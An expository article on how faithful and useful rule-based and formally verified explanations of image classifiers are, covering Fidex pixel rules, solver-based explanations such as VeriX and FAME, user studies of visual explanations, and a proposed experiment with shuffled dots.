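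With the extra conditions x₂ ≤ 0.3 and x₃ ≤ 0.3, the rule would hold throughout its box. Fidex would not add them, because they exclude no training images and the fidelity is already 100%. In a real image, the effects of hundreds of untested pixels can add up in the same way. If each of 776 untested pixels can change a score by 0.01, together they can change it by 7.76, which is far more than x₁ can in the toy network.

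A simple test on MNIST would be to take a zero that satisfies a rule, keep the pixels the rule tests, and copy all the others from a picture of a seven. The new image would still satisfy the rule, but the network would probably classify it as a seven.

In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) ran a test of this kind on Anchors, a method that looks for parts of an image that are almost always enough to determine its class. For 100 MNIST digits, they kept the parts Anchors had selected, on average 495 of the 784 pixels, and overlaid other digits on the image. Of the 100 explanations, 85 held through ten overlays per digit, but only 37 held through 1,000. FidexGlo's rules for MNIST fix the brightness range of five or six pixels, so they should do much worse.

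How faithful a rule needs to be depends on its use. The pictured rule for zero in *Fidex and FidexGlo* was right for all 183 test digits it covered. With 95% confidence, it is wrong for fewer than 1.6% of the new digits it covers, as long as they come from the same source as MNIST. This is good enough for describing how the network treats ordinary digits, but not noisy or manipulated ones. In the paper's peer review, Bologna and his co-authors argue that because the rules have high fidelity, they will be robust to noise if the training took noise into account. This is reasonable for noise similar to that in the training images. A deliberate attack is different, because an attacker can search the rule's box for points that the training images don't cover. Bologna and his co-authors leave such attacks to future research.

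### Checking a whole box at once

Interval arithmetic can sometimes prove that a rule holds throughout its box. It replaces each pixel value with the range that the rule allows, then calculates a range that is certain to contain the classifier's score for every image in the box. For the toy rule "if x₁ > 0.4, then ring", the score lies between −1.2 and 2, so the rule isn't proved. With the two extra conditions, the score lies between 0.2 and 2, which proves that the classifier labels every image in the box a ring. *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance* (Adam and Likas, 2023) uses this kind of calculation to study which inputs a neural network relies on.

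The range may be too wide, though. If two parts of a network both compute x₁ and the next layer subtracts one value from the other, the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Failing to prove a rule this way therefore doesn't show that the rule is false.

A solver is slower but more exact. It is a program that either proves that no image with certain properties exists or finds one. For a rule, the question is whether any image in the box has a different class. Researchers more often use solvers to explain a single image, starting from a stricter definition than Fidex's. A set of pixels S explains why an image v has class c if every image that has the same values as v at the pixels in S also has class c:

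```
for every image x:  if x_i = v_i for all i in S,  then f(x) = c
```

The explanation is *minimal* if this stops being true when any one pixel is removed from S. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) builds such explanations using the theory of prime implicants, the smallest sets of facts that force a logical conclusion.

The usual method starts with all pixels fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For the toy network and the image (1, 0, 0.2), it works as follows:

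1. If x₃ is free, the lowest possible score is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, which is still a ring. So x₃ stays free.
2. If x₂ is free as well, the lowest score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is a bar. So x₂ has to stay fixed.
3. If x₁ is free along with x₃, the lowest score is 0 − 0 − 1 = −1. So x₁ has to stay fixed.

The explanation is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Trying x₂ first would have given x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0.2 instead. Both explanations are minimal and proved, so a proof doesn't make an explanation unique. Proof does solve the problem with the pixels p and q. A solver would reject q at once because the network's answer can change when q is fixed and p is free.

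This method needs only one question per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit. Finding the *smallest* of all minimal explanations is much harder, and *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* cites a proof of this for logical formulas in general. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) illustrates the difference by giving both kinds of explanation for the same input. It studies networks that, like the toy network, process each input separately and add up the results.

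### Pixel counts and running times

According to Wu and colleagues, the earliest solver-based explanations were for networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that distinguished two MNIST digits. They explain larger networks by weakening the guarantee. Their definition lets pixels outside the explanation change only by up to a fixed amount, rather than take any value. The limit is 5% of the brightness range for MNIST, or about 13 grey levels, and 0.5% for a collection of traffic signs.

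| | MNIST digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the explanation, least influential pixels tried first | 181 | 357 |
| Pixels in the explanation, random order | 294 | 384 |
| Time per image, least influential pixels tried first | 175 s | 854 s |
| Pixels with a faster, less exact solver | 331 | 385 |
| Time with that solver | 106 s | 858 s |

The order in which the solver tries pixels makes a large difference for the digits. Trying the least influential pixels first frees as many as possible before the solver reaches the important ones. The less exact solver sometimes can't decide whether a pixel is safe to free, so the pixel stays in the explanation. The explanation is then larger than necessary but still correct.

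An average digit needs 181 pixels fixed at their exact values before the network is certain to keep its answer, even when the other pixels can change by only 13 grey levels. A FidexGlo rule for MNIST has five or six conditions and lets the other pixels take any value. The two results come from different networks, and a minimal explanation may contain many more pixels than the smallest one. Even so, the gap is so large that a typical pixel rule almost certainly fails to match its network somewhere in its box.

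The limit on changes also affects what the picture shows. For one image of a zero, Wu and colleagues found that no change of up to 1% could alter the network's answer, so every pixel was irrelevant and there was nothing to draw. With larger limits, fewer pixels were irrelevant. They suggest colouring each pixel by the largest change at which it is still irrelevant, which brings out the shape of the zero.

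Wu and colleagues' pictures for digits mark many background pixels as well as strokes. In the explanation for a 2, pixels on the left and in the middle have to stay dark, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this rules out a 0 or a 3. This supports the idea that networks can rely on missing ink, although it comes from a different network than Bologna and Hayashi's. For each pixel in the explanation, the method also produces a counterexample, which is an image that the network assigns to a different class when that pixel can change along with those outside the explanation. For one image of a handwritten 1, Wu and colleagues colour the pixels that rule out an 8, a 5 and a 2.

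### Proved intervals

Fixing pixels at exact values gives very narrow explanations. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces each exact value with a set of values, often an interval, and requires the classifier to give the same class for every combination of allowed values. Each set must be large enough that adding any more values would break this guarantee.

For the toy network, the explanation x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 can be widened to

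```
IF x₁ > 0.7 AND x₂ ≤ 0.4 THEN ring
```

The score is then above 1.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 0, whatever the value of x₃. Loosening either limit would require tightening the other. There is again more than one solution, since x₁ > 0.6 and x₂ ≤ 0.2 works equally well.

This rule could be drawn like any other pixel rule, with a green dot on x₁ and a red dot on x₂ over the average of the covered images. The picture wouldn't show whether the rule had been proved or only checked on training images, so the caption would have to include this. A proved rule for a real digit would probably have far more dots, because it has to exclude images that never occur in practice.

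### Larger networks

Recent work has made proved explanations faster to compute. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduces VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that produces smaller explanations in less time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a simplified version of the network and refines it where necessary.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) handles networks with tens of millions of parameters, but still needs about an hour per image. At that speed, explaining all 10,000 MNIST test digits would take more than a year on one machine. The networks also have to be trained in a way that makes proofs easier. The paper also changes the definition so that pixels the solver can't settle may still vary in a restricted way.

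*FAME* (2026) does not have to free pixels one after another. It uses abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes interval arithmetic, and its explanations are consistently smaller and faster to compute than those of VeriX+. It gives the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Its bounds can be too wide, so an explanation may contain unnecessary pixels, and FAME estimates how many.

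*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) argues that solver-based explanations don't suit image classifiers, because computing them efficiently requires a very simple type of model. FAME's results for a ResNet suggest that this is too pessimistic for small images. The 2025 paper's method treats the classifier as a black box and looks for a minimal set of pixels that is enough to reproduce the original class. In one example, a small part of a photograph is enough for the answer "ladybug". A larger set of pixels is also necessary, since removing it changes the answer to "leaf beetle". The method works with any network, but it only shows that the pixels are enough when the rest are hidden, which is much weaker than showing that they are enough whatever the rest contain.

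### Rules also make predictions

*Fidex and FidexGlo* defends pixel rules on different grounds, arguing that they both explain and predict, while a heat map only describes. A heat map of a digit often highlights the strokes whatever the digit is, and a heat map of a suspected melanoma highlights the mole whether the network answers "benign" or "malignant". Boutay and colleagues add that a good explanation should be able to replace the original model. In the peer review of *Fidex and FidexGlo*, a reviewer objected to claims that rules are superior to other explanations, and Bologna and his co-authors replied that they had never made such a claim.

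The argument is good as far as errors are concerned. A rule gives an answer for every image it covers, so we can count how often it disagrees with the network. The rules for CIFAR-10 match the network on only 69% of covered images. Researchers can test heat maps too, for example by hiding the highlighted pixels and running the network again, but a heat map doesn't predict a class for a new image.

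When the rules and the network disagree, the rules are rarely right. Boutay and colleagues' figures show disagreement on 2,345 CIFAR-10 test images. The network is right on about 2,070 of these, and the rules are right on about 90. Boutay and colleagues suggest that rules that disagree with the network may sometimes predict the truth, and they describe a rule for trucks that covers a single test image, which the rule classifies correctly and the network does not.

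The claim that rules can replace the network is weaker, because the published fidelities depend on using the network to handle images that no rule covers and to resolve conflicts between rules. Without the network, the CIFAR-10 rules would leave a quarter of the test images unclassified and would need another way to choose between classes when rules conflict. The MNIST patch rules come much closer to replacing the network, but they still need the patch network to calculate the probabilities they test.

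Correct predictions also don't show that a rule tests the pixels the network uses. The rule about pixel q predicts the network's answer for every training image, and would for every new image in which p and q match. Readers can't predict the network's answers from the usual pictures, because the dots don't show the thresholds.

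## What people can conclude from such pictures

Someone looking at a rule's picture might use it to predict the classifier's answer on a new image, to notice that the classifier relies on a wrong reason, or to name the feature it responds to. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others, so each needs its own test. To test prediction, an experimenter would show the pictures to only some viewers, then compare both groups' guesses with the classifier's answers instead of the true labels. To test whether viewers can spot wrong reasons, an experimenter needs some classifiers with a known flaw and some without, so that false alarms can be measured too. For a name to be credible, several people should arrive at it independently, and changing the named feature in an image should change the classifier's answer.

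No published study appears to have tested average images or threshold overlays on people in any of these ways. The interpretations in the papers, from teeth in happy faces to dark corners in lesion photographs, are therefore the authors' own. Bologna and Fossati end their paper by asking whether physicians would find the conditions relevant to a diagnosis. *RuleMatrix* (2018) includes a user study of drawn rules, but its examples use tables of named measurements, such as features of cells from breast biopsies. For images, the nearest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of visual explanation.

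### Predicting from examples

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tests whether people can predict how strongly a filter in a convolutional network responds to a photograph. For each filter, participants saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly.

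The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time when the references were real photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images, which a program had generated to activate the filter as strongly as possible. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants given a single strong reference were right only 73% of the time with real photographs and about 65% of the time with synthetic images. Experts on such networks did no better than laypeople.

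A rule's average image is also a single artificial image, so these results are a reason to print several images the rule covers next to it, along with some it narrowly excludes. The 92% probably doesn't carry over to rules. Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best possible performance, so they took the new photographs from the extremes of each filter's range. A rule may have to separate two nearly identical digits. Filters also respond to patterns such as stripes, which people can see in examples, whereas nobody could tell from nine zeros that a rule requires pixel 386 to be bright.

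According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), later researchers extended the experiment to nine networks and 720 features and found that more capable networks are not necessarily easier to interpret. Another study, which replaced the human judges with an automatic measure of similarity, traced the differences between networks mainly to a minority of features that are very hard to interpret. Rule sets may have a similar minority, so a study of rule pictures should sample rules at random instead of using only the widest ones.

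Each condition in *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets a threshold on an internal feature of the network, which makes these conditions closer to pixel rules. The method finds the part of an image that a condition depends on by blurring a region and checking whether the condition fails. In the user study, 465 participants looked at images with explanations and the network's answers, then predicted its answers on new images. They predicted significantly better with VisionLogic than with ACE and CRAFT, two established methods that explain answers by recurring visual patterns, for huskies and wolves and for otters and beavers.

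Threshold conditions can evidently help people predict what a network will do, at least when each condition comes with a visible region that the researchers have tested by changing the image. A dot on a single pixel is much harder to interpret, and the published overlays don't include such tests.

The study also shows why a group without explanations is essential. On huskies and wolves, that group averaged 68.2% over three sessions, and people given explanations from ACE averaged 68.7%. On otters and beavers, the ACE group scored 85.5%, which would look like a success if the group without explanations had not scored 89.0%.

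### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 participants each to see whether visual explanations help people tell a network's correct answers from its wrong ones. They tested two kinds of heat map (GradCAM and BagNet) and two methods that compare parts of an image with patches from training images (ProtoPNet and ProtoTree). Most of the studies used photographs of birds, with species names hidden so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

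In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. In another, they saw four answers with explanations and picked the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column of the table covers only birds that the network had classified correctly.

| Method | Correct answers believed | Wrong answers believed | Correct answer picked out of four |
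|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the network's wrong answers with every method. When the network misclassified the bird, they picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

Rule pictures probably have the same problem, since a rule's average image tends to look like its class whatever the rule tests. But Kim and colleagues did not study pictures that describe a network's general behaviour, and a rule's average image partly does that.

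ProtoTree is the closest of the four to a rule, because each step tests whether the similarity between a patch and part of the image exceeds a threshold. The full tree has up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they could follow the logic, but their similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the network's (0.06).

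The patch rules of Boutay and colleagues can have the same mismatch, but pixel rules don't. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE's ratings are unreliable because people have to rate vague qualities on a fine-grained scale. This objection applies more to the similarity ratings than to the choice between four answers.

Poor explanations can also do harm. In experiments described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people studied five examples of a classifier's answers and then predicted seven more. One classifier was deliberately biased, again using photographs of huskies and wolves. People who received uninformative explanations predicted the answers less accurately than people who received none.

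The only evidence that rule pictures help anyone spot a wrong reason is the dark corner in the lesion photographs. That was an easy case, because nobody expects to diagnose a lesion from the corner of the frame. If one clinic's camera instead made every lesion slightly darker, the dots would fall on the lesion itself and the rule would seem medically sound. A test with planted flaws should include both kinds of flaw.

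### Short rules and convincing rules

A reader can also ignore the picture and read the rule as text. Researchers often measure how hard this is by the number of rules. Freitas (2013), in *Comprehensible classification models*, argues for judging classifiers by their comprehensibility as well as their accuracy. As Bologna and Hayashi summarise the argument, a small rule set isn't necessarily comprehensible, and size has several drawbacks as the only measure. Freitas proposes "prediction-explanation size", which depends strongly on the number of conditions per rule, because a reader can understand one prediction without reading the whole rule set.

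By this measure, the 22,233 patch rules for CIFAR-10 are easier to read than their number suggests, since each has only four conditions on average. But overlaps can reverse this advantage, because several rules may apply to the same image. An average MNIST digit satisfies about 14.5 patch rules with 3.2 conditions each, so a reader would have to read about 46 conditions to see everything that applies to it. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) identifies such overlaps as a burden in classifiers that add up the contributions of many rules, even when each rule is readable. Extracted rules are easier in one respect, because one rule for the class the network predicted is enough to state a reason.

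Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish between comprehensible rules, which people can apply with few mistakes, and plausible rules, which people accept as explanations. They showed online participants 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule of similar coverage, and asked which was more plausible. People tended to prefer the longer rules about poisonous mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and preference) and about the quality of living in cities (0.20). For traffic accidents and films, length made no clear difference. Earlier studies of how well people could use a model found that larger models led to more errors and slower answers.

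People may prefer longer rules because they describe more. In an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a trunk is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but size, grey skin, tusks and big ears give a better idea of what an elephant is. Like the trunk, the dots on an overlay only help tell classes apart, while the average image behind them shows the whole object. The average image may therefore make a rule more convincing without adding any conditions.

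Some people also misunderstand "and". When the researchers added quiz questions to check that participants knew all conditions had to hold at once, the failure rate on the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the rules about cities and from 13% to 44% for those about mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. An overlay doesn't show the "and", so a viewer could easily mistake eight dots for eight separate pieces of evidence. The caption should state that every condition must hold.

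In a third experiment, participants saw how many films each rule covered and how often the rule was right. They preferred rules that were right more often, but the number of films had no clear effect on their choice. In one pair, one rule was right for 53% of 55 films and the other for 52% of 995. If readers of rule pictures behave similarly, they may put too much trust in a picture averaged from four lesions, even when the caption gives the number of images covered.

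### From marked pixels to "the lower hole"

Bologna and Fossati acknowledge that their algorithm finds only discriminating pixels. People supply features such as "the lower hole of 8" from their knowledge of digits. For medical images, Bologna and Fossati recommend help from specialists.

Naming the rule after a hole adds a requirement that the rule doesn't contain. A hole is an empty area completely surrounded by ink, but a red dot only means that one pixel must be dark. A seven can meet that condition without having a hole there, and even several red dots together don't require a closed loop.

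Testing the network on two altered eights would help show whether it responds to the hole or to the marked pixels. In one, the experimenter erases a part of the lower loop that contains no marked pixels, which opens the hole but still meets all of the rule's conditions. In the other, the experimenter keeps the loop closed and adds the same amount of ink to the marked pixels. If the network relies on a closed hole, the first change should affect its answer more often than the second.

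Networks may use some patterns that people have no name for. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked most of each CIFAR-10 image, keeping only a small set of pixels that was enough for a network to give its original answer. On average, the networks remained at least 99% confident with fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024. People could not make out any meaningful feature in what remained. One network correctly classified 94.8% of the 5% pixel subsets selected using that network, but a second network of the same design correctly classified only 25.8% of them, so even similar networks can rely on different patterns.

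Carter and colleagues found that, for one of their networks, many of the selected pixels lay along the bottom border of the image. They traced this to the way their algorithm broke ties, but a viewer could have interpreted the pixels as "the ground beneath the object". Ties can mislead readers of Fidex's pictures in the same way.

Researchers who look for features inside vision networks have started to demand more than a convincing picture. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires explanations to be interpretable, testable in controlled experiments, and usable for making precise changes to the model's behaviour. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a feature's examples may look coherent even if it has no effect on the network's answers. By these standards, "the lower hole of 8" is a reasonable hypothesis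 that still needs testing.

Researchers could also test how much of the name comes from the background by asking one group to describe the dots on the average image and another to describe the same dots on a blank grid. If only the first group mentions a hole, the idea of a hole came from the average image.

### A test with shuffled dots

The simplest way to test whether viewers learn anything from the dots is to compare the real dots with false ones. An experimenter could pick 40 rules at random from one network's MNIST rule set, excluding those that cover fewer than 30 training images, and make a false version of each rule's picture. The false version would have the same average image and the same number of red and green dots, but the dots would be in different places.

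Each dot should move to an untested pixel with about the same brightness in the average image and about the same distance from the edge of the stroke. If the dots moved to random positions, viewers could recognise the arrangement as random without understanding the rule, because real red dots tend to lie in dark areas close to the strokes and real green dots on bright areas.

In the first part, 50 people would see both versions of each picture side by side and try to choose the real one. A viewer who guessed would get 20 out of 40 right on average, and would get 26 or more right about 4% of the time.

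The second part would measure prediction with 150 new participants in three equal groups. One group would see the real dots, one the false dots and one no dots. For each rule, participants would get two test images, only one of which the rule covers, and choose the covered one. Both images would show the same digit, since participants could otherwise answer by reading the digits. The images should also be equally similar to the average image, so that participants can't work out the answer from the background alone.

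The group without dots is necessary because false dots may mislead people, as uninformative explanations did in the experiments with huskies and wolves. If people do better with the real dots than with the false ones, but no better than with the plain average, the real dots haven't helped. A simple program could check each dot's pixel in both images, counting anything above half brightness as ink, and its score would serve as an upper benchmark. If the program does well and people don't, the dots contain useful information that people can't extract by eye.

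People might recognise the real dots without predicting any better, in which case the dots would look sensible but have little practical use. Dots that people fail to recognise might still improve their predictions, because a dot in an odd place can be informative.

It is easier to test whether viewers can predict which images a rule covers than whether they can predict the network's answer. The network is right on nearly every digit, so viewers can usually predict its answer by reading the digit, without using the rule pictures. To test predictions of the network's answer, the experimenter could blend fives with eights, show viewers rule pictures for both classes, and ask which answer the network gives to each blend.

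The test would cost about $550, assuming ten minutes for the first part, fifteen for the second, and the $12 hourly rate that Kim and colleagues paid. Their study took seven minutes per person and cost about $70 for 50 people. Laypeople can take the test with digits, but skin lesions would require dermatologists. That version would answer part of the question that Bologna and Fossati left open.
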